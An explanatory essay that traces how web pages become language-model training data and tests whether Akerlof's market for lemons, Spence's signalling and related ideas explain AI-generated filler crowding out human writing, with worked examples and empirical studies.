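# Does AI-generated text drive human writing out of training data? Akerlof's market for lemons applied to the scraped web

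## How web pages become training data

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it, and much of the text it learns from comes from the public web. Language models had written almost none of those pages before chatbots spread in late 2022, but now they write many of the new ones. Some of that output is filler, text with little information of its own that people publish to occupy space or earn clicks. Filler is cheap to make, and at a glance it can pass for the work of a careful writer. If nobody can tell filler from human writing, does filler come to make up most of what models learn from?

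Economics gives a reason to suspect that AI-generated text drives human writing out of training data. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers cannot see quality, sellers of good products may withdraw until mostly bad ones, the "lemons", are left. Here the closest equivalent to a buyer is the curator, whoever decides which text enters a training corpus, the collection from which a model learns. A separate worry is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy or variety. How far either worry applies depends on how web pages become training data, which involves much more than copying them.

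### From a website to a crawl

A model can learn from a roofing contractor's page on how to find a leak only after a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, has copied it. The largest public collection of such copies belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that gives its data away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had used filtered Common Crawl data to train at least 64% of them.

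The crawler may find the contractor's page through a link from another site or through a sitemap, a list of pages that a site offers to crawlers. It gives priority to addresses near the well-connected core of the web, so it may not visit a business site with few links to it. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the dataset "a sample of the web" and says it generally holds a random selection of a site's pages. The contractor can also use a file called robots.txt to mark parts of the site off limits to crawlers, and Common Crawl obeys it. Some AI companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) names one, ClaudeBot, which the company says respects paywalls, password protection and, "where appropriate", robots.txt.

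A single crawl favours new material. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so that it can visit newly discovered pages and those that change often. About a third of the August 2026 crawl, 0.7 billion addresses out of 2.14 billion pages, had not appeared in any earlier crawl, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If the contractor never changes the page again, it may be missing from the latest crawl but remain in an older one. Curators usually pool many crawls, old and new. Adding many AI-written pages therefore lowers the human share of the pool without removing the text that people wrote earlier.

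### Extraction, duplicates and filters

The crawler stores the page's underlying code, which includes menus, sign-up buttons and footers, so anyone building a training set has to extract the contractor's advice from it. Hugging Face documented its tests of each step in building *FineWeb*, an open dataset drawn from 96 crawls, and it tested extraction first. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page. The team processed one 2019 crawl twice, once from that version and once with an extraction tool it chose itself. The plain-text version yielded about 254 billion tokens, and the tool yielded about 200 billion. (A token is the unit in which a model takes in text, a short word or a piece of a longer one.) The smaller set was much better for training, since many of the extra tokens in the larger one came from menus and other text around the main content.

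*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the next step, which is to filter pages with simple rules. First, a blocklist removes spam and adult sites. Other rules then discard pages that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves. A language classifier then keeps only the English pages.

Duplicates are a larger problem than they sound. The same page turns up in crawl after crawl, and other sites copy it. Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, from each text and compare fingerprints instead of pages. Near-copies take more work. Hugging Face used a method called MinHash, which cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 small fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree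 in at least one group. For two pages with similarity *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The comparison covers words and ignores meaning. If another site gives the contractor's advice in fresh sentences, both pages stay in. And if the other site copied the page nearly word for word, the original may be the one that goes: the Olmo 3 team kept whichever near-copy the crawler had fetched most recently.

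A quality filter, which can be a rule or a classifier, then scores each remaining page and discards those below a threshold. For an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model, Llama 3, rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team used those ratings to train a much smaller classifier that needed less compute, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens, and dropped every page that scored below 3, which removed 92% of the dataset. The Olmo 3 team trained its classifier with question-and-answer and chatbot datasets as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. It used the scores to sort pages into 20 tiers within each of 24 topics, so that it could leave out the lowest tiers and repeat the best pages up to seven times.

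Hugging Face concedes that "quality" is hard to define and that people cannot always see it by looking at a document. To test a filter, the team trained two small models, one on filtered data and one on the same data without that filter, and compared their scores on standard tests. By this measure, good text is text that makes the next model score better. Neither pipeline, as its makers describe it, checks who or what wrote a page.

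The Olmo 3 team published its document counts, which show how much each step removes from the web portion of the corpus:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages in 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
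| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Roughly one captured page in eighty reaches the model. Far less distinct writing is lost than that ratio suggests, because so many captures are repeats of the same page. Other teams see similar proportions. *CuraWeb* (2026) went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies alone.

### Mixing and pretraining

Pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix. Academic PDFs add 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, and most of the rest comes from mathematical web pages and research papers. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.04%. The Olmo 3 team chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and using the results to predict which mixture would work best.

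The next step is pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model starts with random values in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens might leave some trace of a fact from the contractor's page in the weights. The Olmo 3 team then trained its model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, in a shorter stage it calls midtraining.

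Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions public web data, other datasets and synthetic data, and names deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods, but gives no counts. Developers that do give details appear to follow the usual sequence. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes extraction, rule-based filters, deduplication and model-based filters on crawls up to October 2025.

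### Human, edited, filler, synthetic

Text on the web differs in origin and purpose, but discussions of AI text often ignore these differences. If the contractor thought of the advice and typed it, the text is human. If the contractor typed a rough draft and had a chatbot tidy the grammar, it is human text edited with AI. The knowledge is still the contractor's, but the sentences are partly the chatbot's. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by separating who had a text's ideas from who wrote its prose. Edited text also varies widely. *MixDetect* (2026) distinguishes how much of a text an edit touches from how heavily it changes those parts, since a light polish throughout and one rewritten paragraph can add up to the same amount of change.

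Filler reaches the crawl because it is on the web, though no one meant it for training. For example, a site owner who knows nothing about roofs asks a model for two hundred articles on leaks and puts advertisements beside them. Synthetic data is text that a developer generates on purpose for training, with control over its source and quality. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests the instruction, the generating model and the source text separately, and uses the best combination to make a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Some synthetic data rephrases existing web pages, and some is textbook-style writing produced from scratch, as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes. The Olmo 3 team labels more than half of the model's midtraining tokens as synthetic, including multiple-choice questions generated from Reddit threads.

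The term "synthetic data" has no settled meaning. Hugging Face uses it both for text that curators commission from AI models and for AI-written pages that turn up in a crawl. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its disclosure template for AI developers lists scraped data and synthetic data as separate sources. The distinction between commissioned and scraped text matters for the lemons argument because a curator who commissions a text knows where it came from.

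Many pages fall outside these groups. A company may have a model write an accurate manual for its own product, and the result is AI-written but not filler. Whether a model wrote a text is a separate question from how useful the text is to a reader or for training a model. People produced worthless pages long before chatbots. When Hugging Face examined a crawl from 2013, it found that one method of removing duplicates had left behind a lot of advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

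Low quality is also harder to establish than authorship. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI text. They asked 19 people, from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy, what makes a text slop. Their answers included irrelevance, factual errors, repetition, thin content and poor coherence, all of which can also occur in text written without AI. Three professional copy-editors then judged the same set of texts. They agreed little better than chance on which ones were slop overall, although they often marked the same passages as faulty.

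### What a detector reports

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It relies on patterns in the words because it has no record of how the text was written. It usually outputs a score or a label. Desai and colleagues, for example, use a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the share of a text that AI produced, and they count a text as AI at 0.5 or above. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels texts as human, mixed or AI.

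Two kinds of error follow. The false-positive rate is the fraction of human texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of AI texts that it misses. Take 1,000 pages, of which people wrote 800 and a model wrote 200, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It flags 8 of the human pages and 180 of the AI pages. That makes 188 flags, or 18.8% of the pages, when the true share is 20%. Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

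(0.188 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01 − 0.10) = 0.20

The same detector's flags are much less reliable where AI text is rare. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000 pages, the detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the pages it flags are human-written. This matters to a curator who wants to discard individual pages, but a researcher who wants only the overall share of AI text can correct for it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does so with a more elaborate model that lets error rates vary by language and type of site.

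The correction is only as accurate as its error rates. False positives are fairly easy to measure on old text. Visokay and colleagues use crawls from before 2022, where almost any flag must be a mistake. Measuring false negatives requires texts that a model is known to have written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but it gives no false-negative rate because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Researchers rely instead on collections of texts with known authorship, which may not resemble what is on the web.

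When a model has edited human writing, whether a detector has made an error depends on how AI text is defined. One collection of edited texts includes human documents in which a model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues count these as AI prose because a model has worked on them. The detector Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Classifying a document just below that threshold as human is therefore a miss under Desai and colleagues' definition but correct under Pangram's, so they did not score Pangram on edited texts.

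## Akerlof's market for lemons, step by step

Detectors make mistakes and quality is hard to judge, so a curator often takes in pages without knowing how good they are. A used-car buyer has a similar problem, and the seller usually knows more about the car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what this gap in knowledge can do to a market. He said he chose the car market because it is concrete and easy to understand, rather than for its realism.

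Akerlof started from a familiar complaint, that a new car loses much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. He attributed the drop to what owners learn about their cars, rather than to the usual explanation, the joy of owning something new. The buyer of a new car does not know whether it is good or a lemon, but has a fair idea after driving it for a while. If nearly new cars sold for as much as new ones, anyone with a lemon could sell it and buy another new car, with a fresh chance of getting a good one. Used cars therefore have to sell for less. At that lower price, the owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth and may prefer to keep it, so most used cars on sale are lemons.

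### Why no car sells

In the paper's main example, each car has a quality *x* between 0 and 2, and every quality in that range is equally common. An owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. If both could see *x*, a car of quality 1 would sell for between 1 and 1.5, and both would gain.

Now suppose that only the owner can see *x*. All cars look the same to buyers, so they all sell at a single price, *p*. Owners sell only if the price is at least what the car is worth to them, so the cars on offer are those with a quality between 0 and *p*. Since every quality is equally common, the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer who picks one of these cars can expect it to be worth

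1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

which is less than the price. The same is true at any price up to 2. Above 2 every car is on offer, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Lowering the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars leave each time:

| Price | Quality of cars on offer | Average quality | Most that buyers will pay |
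|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 to 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 0 to 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 0 to 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Each step cuts what buyers will pay by a quarter, so after ten steps they would pay only about 0.11. The steps are an illustration. Akerlof's model has no sequence in time, only a market with no price at which both sides would trade. Raising the price does not help either. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, explains why with an example about paintings that uses the same proportions. Each extra dollar on the price brings better paintings onto the market but raises their average value to buyers by only 75 cents.

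The cars would still sell if owners knew as little about their quality as buyers do, a case Akerlof uses for comparison. Every car would then count as average, with a quality of 1, so owners would accept 1 and buyers would pay up to 1.5. By his calculation, the market with unequal knowledge loses half a unit of value for every car that would otherwise have been sold.

The complete collapse depends on the numbers. If the worst car had a quality of 1 instead of 0, then at a price of 2 the average quality would be 1.5. Buyers would pay up to 2.25, and every car could sell. If the worst car had a quality of 0.2, only cars up to a quality of 0.6 would sell. The market would also survive if buyers valued each car at twice what its owner did. Hidden quality does the most damage when some goods are nearly worthless and buyers value the goods only a little more than sellers do.

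This process is adverse selection, a term Akerlof took from insurance. People over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance in the United States at the time, and he asked why insurers did not simply charge them more. He answered that applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does. When the premium goes up, the healthiest people drop out first, which leaves the insurer with sicker customers and a reason to raise the premium again. He cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Adverse selection may not explain the whole difference, since most medical insurance was group insurance, which favoured people healthy enough to hold a job.

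### When only the good cars leave

A market can also lose its good products and carry on. Suppose that cars come in two kinds:

| | Worth to a buyer | Worth to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | 100 | 80 |
| Lemon | 40 | 20 |

Let λ be the share of good cars among all the cars that people might sell. If every owner sells, a car picked at random is worth 100λ + 40(1 − λ) to a buyer. Competition between buyers pushes the price up to that value, so the pooled price, the single price for both kinds, is

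40 + 60λ

Owners of good cars will sell only if they get at least 80. That requires 60λ to be at least 40, so λ must be at least 2/3.

If λ = 0.5, the pooled price would be 70, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they withdraw. Buyers realise that any car still on offer is a lemon and will pay no more than 40. That is enough for the owners of lemons, who would accept 20, so all the lemons sell and none of the good cars do. With 100 cars, trade could have created 2,000 units of value, 20 for each car, but it creates only 1,000. Akerlof counts the loss from honest sales that never happen among the costs of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

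Good cars can disappear from the market even if people own as many as before. Suppose there are 100 good cars and 40 lemons. The pooled price is about 83, and everyone sells. Then 20 more lemons arrive. The share of good cars falls from 71% to 62.5%, the pooled price falls to 77.50, and all 100 good cars leave the market. Filler looks dangerous because it could reduce the number of good products on offer by lowering their share. But a lower share has this effect only because the price falls and owners respond to it.

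Lemons do harm even when the good cars stay on the market. At λ = 0.7 the pooled price is 82, so the owner of a lemon gets 82 for a car worth 40 to the buyer, while the owner of a good car gets 18 less than the car is worth to the buyer. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for offering a better product goes to the whole group of sellers, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse.

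The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. Even at λ = 0.7, if buyers expected only lemons and offered 40, only owners of lemons would sell, and the buyers would seem to have been right. A buyer could end this by offering 81, which would attract every owner and bring in cars worth 82 on average. At λ = 0.5 this wouldn't work, because any price high enough to attract good cars would lose the buyer money.

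The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written when Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz won the Nobel prize in economics, gives the general condition for good products to leave the market. They leave if their owners value them more highly than buyers value an average product. The outcome therefore depends on both the number of lemons and the lowest price that sellers of good products will accept.

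### Gresham's law

Gresham's law is the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other, so after a while only the coins with less silver circulate. Akerlof saw his result as a modified version of this law, but he also explained where the comparison fails.

Good and bad coins exchange at the same rate, as do good and bad cars, and that is why the good ones disappear. The rates are equal for different reasons, since both sides of a payment can presumably tell a light coin from a heavy one, but only the seller of a car knows whether it is a lemon. A better way to test coins would therefore change little, whereas letting light and heavy coins trade at different values would remove the reason to hoard the heavy ones. For cars, a cheap and reliable test would be enough, since buyers would then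 pay more for good ones.

### Guarantees, brand names, chains and licences

Akerlof argued that many institutions arise to counteract uncertainty about quality. His first example is the guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Brand names also help, because disappointed customers can stop buying from the firm. A firm can also put an established name on a new product to give buyers some assurance before anyone has tried it.

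Hotel and restaurant chains work in much the same way. Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants were most common on highways between cities, where few customers are local. A traveller who doesn't know the area can expect a better hamburger from the chain than from the average local restaurant, while residents can usually find somewhere they like more. (A publisher's name can give readers similar assurance about an article.) His last example is licensing, such as for doctors, lawyers and barbers. He adds that school diplomas, doctorates and even the Nobel Prize partly serve to certify skill.

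People who can judge quality can also make a living from that skill. In the car example, a merchant who can recognise a good car and guarantee it to others may earn up to the difference between what the owner would accept and what the buyer would pay. Akerlof saw a drawback in such institutions, which are large by nature and so can concentrate power.

Sellers of good products want to reveal their quality if they can do it credibly. Autor supposes that owners of paintings can get a free and trustworthy appraisal. The owners of above-average paintings all want one, because otherwise buyers will treat their paintings as average. Their appraisals lower the average quality of the paintings that remain, so the owners of the best of those want an appraisal too, and so on down to the worst painting. Now the good products lower the price of the bad ones. If an appraisal costs $5,000, however, only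 paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners repay the fee, and in his example the others do not sell.

### Spence's condition for a signal

Where no appraisal exists, a seller can try to prove quality by doing something costly. Saying that a car is good proves nothing, because the owner of a lemon can say it too. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when a buyer can learn about quality from a costly action. His buyers are employers, who cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and his main example of a signal is education.

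In his example, half-able and fully able workers produce 1 and 2 units respectively. Education adds nothing to what either of them produces. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, but costs a more productive worker only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. With *y*\* set at 1.5, the workers are left with:

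| | Less productive worker | More productive worker |
|---|---|---|
| No education | 1 | 1 |
| Education of 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more productive workers find the education worthwhile, so the employers' belief that educated applicants are better is correct. This requires 2 − *y*\* to be below 1, so that the less productive workers skip the education, and 2 − *y*\*/2 to be above 1, so that the more productive workers get it. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2.

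The general condition is that a signal must cost low-quality sellers more than it costs high-quality ones. If education cost every worker the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal can therefore lose its value when everyone can produce it easily, as may have happened to fluent prose. A signal can also meet this condition and still fail. In Spence's example, workers can get only one or three units of education. One unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units cost the more productive workers more than the extra pay.

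Signals can be wasteful even when they work. Raising *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't sort the workers any better, and the more productive ones need more education for the same result. Everyone can even end up getting an education that reveals nothing, because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive.

### Used cars in practice

Akerlof's idea became more famous than the evidence from used cars justifies. In *The Markup for Lemons*, Offer (2007) points out that the 1970 paper gave no evidence from the car market. He studied American and British prices from the 1950s and 1960s and found that cars did not lose exceptional value in their first year. The drop that owners notice comes mostly from the gap between dealers' selling and buying prices. Factory and dealer warranties covered much of the risk of lemons, although adverse selection appeared as cars grew older.

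*Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger effect, using a model fitted to records of car ownership, income and wealth in Denmark from 1992 to 2009. It estimates that someone who sells a car after one year loses 19% of its original price to expected depreciation and another 12% because buyers cannot see its quality. After two years, the loss from hidden quality is 6%. These figures depend on the model, since the records do not show a car's hidden defects. The Danish market did not collapse, partly because people who lost income sold good cars to raise money.

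Later theoretical work also qualifies Akerlof's result. Lizzeri and Hendel (1999), in *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, modelled new and used cars together and found that the used market never shuts down. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, showed that a wider gap in knowledge does not always reduce the gains from trade. Tests on real markets have given mixed results, in part because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, signals and other remedies remove some of the effect that researchers are looking for. A market may therefore work well because such remedies are already in place.

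### What the result needs

Hidden quality drives out good products in the way Akerlof described only if five conditions hold. The examples use the two kinds of car above, in equal numbers.

1. There is a price, which is the same for all goods that look alike and falls when buyers expect worse ones. If buyers paid 80 regardless of the mix, no owner of a good car would have a reason to leave.
2. Buyers cannot see quality before the deal. If they could, good cars would sell for between 80 and 100, and lemons for between 20 and 40.
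3. Sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Owners who did not know which kind of car they had would value it at 50 on average, and buyers would pay up to 70, so all the cars could sell.
4. Sellers of good products have a higher reservation value, the lowest price they will accept, and it is more than buyers will pay for an average product. If the owners of good cars would accept 40, they would sell however many lemons there were.
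5. Sellers are free to withdraw. An owner who urgently needs cash may sell a good car for 70, or even for 40.

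## Where scraping resembles a lemons market and where it does not

Several writers have compared AI content to used cars, mostly without considering training data. In *AI-generated lemons*, Howell and Potgieter (2023) feared that easily produced, poor text would crowd out better writing in scientific journals and on social media. *When Art Becomes a Lemon* applies the idea to art, on the premise that people may value human work more but cannot recognise it. The designer Frank Chimero, in *Selling Lemons*, thinks the whole internet has reached its "lemon stage". He leaves the argument about AI content to his readers because he finds it "fairly straightforward". The argument is harder to apply to scraped text, because a crawler buys nothing and only some of Akerlof's five conditions hold.

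### Hidden origin and cheap filler

Like a used-car buyer, a curator often knows less than the other side, in this case about who or what wrote a page. The site owner with two hundred generated articles on leaks knows that a model wrote them and may have reasons not to say so. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* gives one such reason, which is that American law grants copyright only to human-authored works, so anyone may copy much of what AI produces.

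Filler also costs far less to make than careful writing. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes AI content as much cheaper than human work and increasingly hard to tell from it. When a long, orderly article took days to write, its length and order were some evidence of care. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) argues that readers lose this evidence once such an article costs almost nothing to produce. In Spence's terms, the signal no longer costs a careless publisher more than a careful one.

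Sellers in Akerlof's market know the quality of their cars. Publishers know more than curators about who wrote a page, but they may know no more about its value for training. A site owner who knows nothing about roofs can't say which of the two hundred articles are wrong. The roofing contractor knows that the advice on the firm's own page works, but not whether a curator's filter will accept the page. If neither publishers nor curators knew a page's quality, their ignorance alone would not drive out the good pages.

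AI-written text also isn't always the lemon. A company's AI-written manual, for example, can be accurate. If a text's origin had no connection with its quality, a curator would lose nothing by not knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### No price to fall

Lemons drive out good cars by lowering the price, but scrapers usually pay nothing for text. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) write in *Market Design for AI* that AI firms have taken content "largely without human creators' consent, compensation, or credit". The contractor got nothing from AI companies for the page when nearly all web text was human and gets nothing now, so more filler cannot lower the payment.

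Dai and colleagues conclude that free scraping destroys the incentive to create. In their model, a creator's effort is proportional to the price the AI firm pays, so a price of zero produces no effort. This result assumes that the firm's payment is the creator's only reward. But the contractor wrote the page to attract customers, other people write for subscribers, advertising money or reputation, and people filled the web with text long before AI companies wanted it. Dai and colleagues also use "market for lemons" to describe how good models replace costly human originality in the long run. Yet the buyer in their model knows how original each creator is and can verify effort, so hidden quality does not cause the damage.

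Some AI companies do pay for text. The Open Markets Institute, in *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, describes an emerging licensing market with many ad hoc deals. A company that licenses an archive knows who the publisher is and can decline to renew, so the purchase is more like buying a used car from an established dealer than from a stranger.

The owner of a good car also gives it up by selling it, but a text is still available after it is copied. Ten companies can copy the contractor's page, and homeowners can still read it. The contractor may therefore lose nothing by letting a crawler in, and the lowest acceptable payment may be zero. A writer who expects the finished model to answer readers' questions and reduce visits will want more. That writer has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how much filler the crawl contains.

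Writers can withdraw their work, as car owners can withdraw their cars, by blocking crawlers or putting up a paywall. But this affects only future copies, and a page deleted today may survive in a crawl from 2019. Old text does go out of date, since a 2019 crawl cannot describe a product released in 2026.

The curator's biggest advantage is being able to test text after acquiring it, as Hugging Face did with its small models, and discard whatever does not help. A car buyer who could try every car for a month and keep only the best would have little to fear from lemons. However, the curator's tests measure the effect of large batches, so a filler page can go unnoticed in a good batch.

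### Share and amount

Suppose that people publish 100 pages a month on some subject, and then 300 machine-written pages a month start to appear alongside them. The share of pages written by people falls from 100% to 25%, but the amount people write stays at 100 pages a month because no writer has left.

Now suppose that human output falls to 60 pages while machine output stays at 300. The share drops to 16.7%, and this time the amount has dropped too. But the share would also be 16.7% if people had kept writing 100 pages and machine output had risen to 500:

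| | Human pages a month | Machine pages a month | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine pages arrive | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| People write less | 60 | 300 | 16.7% |
| People write as before, machines write more | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |

A study that measures only the share cannot distinguish the last two cases. AI text has driven out human writing only if the amount of human writing has fallen because of the AI text.

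The human share can still matter to a curator when nobody has stopped writing. A curator who takes all 400 pages gets all 100 human ones, but one who has room for only 100 pages and picks them at random gets about 25. A detector could not recover the 40 pages that people did not write, but it could raise the human share of the pool. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%, it would remove one human page and 270 machine pages, leaving a pool that is 77% human.

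Old text can hide a fall in new human writing. Suppose a curator already holds 10,000 human pages and adds everything new for a year, including 300 AI-generated pages a month. If people write 100 pages a month, the pool is 75.7% human at the end of the year, and if they write only 60, it is 74.9% human. A 40% fall in new human writing lowers the human share of the pool by less than one percentage point, so anyone checking whether human writers are withdrawing has to count new human pages.

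### Dilution, Gresham's law and a polluted commons

An alternative description, dilution, requires neither a falling price nor a deceived buyer. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cheap works entering a market faster than its sales, revenue and top ranks can grow, so that the average work earns less and gets less attention. Cheap production fits this description better than it fits Akerlof's model, in which the cars already exist.

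Scraping resembles Gresham's law in one respect, since scrapers pay the same for good and bad text, which is nothing. A publisher might therefore keep its best work for subscribers or paying licensees and leave the filler where anyone can copy it. Scrapers would then lose access to human writing even though no less of it existed.

Mitra and colleagues describe AI content as pollution, and credit the writer Erik Hoel with calling it a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user of a shared resource gains by using more of it, while everyone shares the harm. The owner of the filler site keeps the advertising money, and every reader and curator has to do more sorting. Text differs from the usual example, an overgrazed pasture, because it doesn't run out when people use it. Akerlof's example of rice at Indian bazaars is closer. He wrote that sellers deliberately added stones of the same colour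 and shape as the grains, and shoppers had to pick them out. The rice was all still there, but it took longer to prepare. Likewise, a curator who wants the 100 human pages now has to check 400.

These processes can happen together, but they make different predictions:

| Description | New human text | Effect of reliable labels for AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Lemons | Falls, and the work that costs most to make goes first | Human work earns more, and writers return |
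| Dilution | Falls where income no longer covers costs | Little, if readers accept AI work as a substitute |
| Gresham's law | Moves from the open web to paywalls and licences | None, unless good text also earns more |
| Pollution | Need not fall | Sorting becomes cheaper |

Markets that label AI work are a useful test because hidden origin cannot explain why human sellers leave them. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a stock image platform that charges the same price for every image and requires labels on those made with AI. The platform began accepting AI images in December 2022 but kept them out of some markets, which served as a comparison. About 23% of the artists who did not use AI left, although total sales rose by 39%. The artists who stayed produced better images, judged by predicted sales, which suggests that the weaker artists left, whereas in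 Akerlof's market the best sellers leave first.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar decline in human posting on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art that flags AI posts. After an AI image generator for that style appeared in October 2022, illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists, whose work was harder to generate. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Both studies are consistent with dilution, but they concern pictures, and writers may react differently.

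Self-published novels are closer to web text. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the detector Pangram over the full text of 14,419 of them, all sold on Amazon without disclosing AI use. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned 11.3% of the revenue, while those with no detected AI text made up 62.9% and earned 72.5%, so readers did not treat them as interchangeable. Still, in seven of eight genres, books with no detected AI text released in 2025 earned less per selling title, up to 90 days after release, than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where they earned 35% more. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there.

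This also looks like dilution, but it is a correlation, and other differences between genres could explain it. The books carried no labels, so a lemons effect could also have contributed. Models also differ on who is most at risk. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts that AI will take over the low end of a market and shrink the middle.

### How readers and advertisers could bring lemons back

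Writers do not sell to crawlers, but many sell to readers and advertisers, and that income can fall. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, traces this process furthest, from buyers who stop checking how a work was made to human producers who give up. He argues that as they do, training data contains more output from existing models and the risk of model collapse grows, but he does not measure this last step.

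Suppose that a human article is worth 10 to whoever pays for it, a filler article is worth 2, and the human one costs 5 to write. If payers cannot tell them apart, every article earns the average,

2 + 8λ

where λ is now the human share. Human writers cover their costs as long as λ is at least 37.5%. With 100 human articles a month, that leaves room for about 167 machine-written ones. With 300, the share is 25% and each article earns only 4. Writers begin to quit, although payers would have given up to 10 for work they knew to be human. As they quit, the average falls towards 2, which still pays for filler. The fall in share has now caused a fall in amount, and the next crawl finds fewer new human pages even though the crawler did nothing to discourage anyone.

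Payers could check each article first. In Cao's framework, this is worthwhile only if the check costs no more than its reliability, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the difference in value. Here the difference is 8, so a check with a reliability of 0.5 is worthwhile only if it costs 4 or less. Lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish invented citations. A reader who wants to fix a leak has much less reason to check who wrote the instructions. Even a label may not change what a page or video earns. Cao notes that, according to YouTube, disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money.

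The lemons argument applies less well to advertisers. Mitra and colleagues report that online advertising funds news sites written almost entirely by AI. If visitors to such a site buy as much as anyone else, the advertiser loses nothing, so the page is not a lemon for the advertiser. A lemons effect occurs only if visits to filler pages are worth less and advertisers respond by paying less for all pages that look alike.

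Reputation could also block this route, as brand names do in other markets. *Trusted News Sites May Benefit From AI Generated Fakes* reports on a working paper suggesting that trusted news organisations may win subscribers who are tired of sorting through slop themselves. *The OnlyFans Economy* describes a case where buyers can verify that they are paying a person. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, paid human creators more than $5.8 billion in 2024, even though AI-generated pornography was flooding the market. The danger is greater for writers whom readers find once, through a search, and do not know by name.

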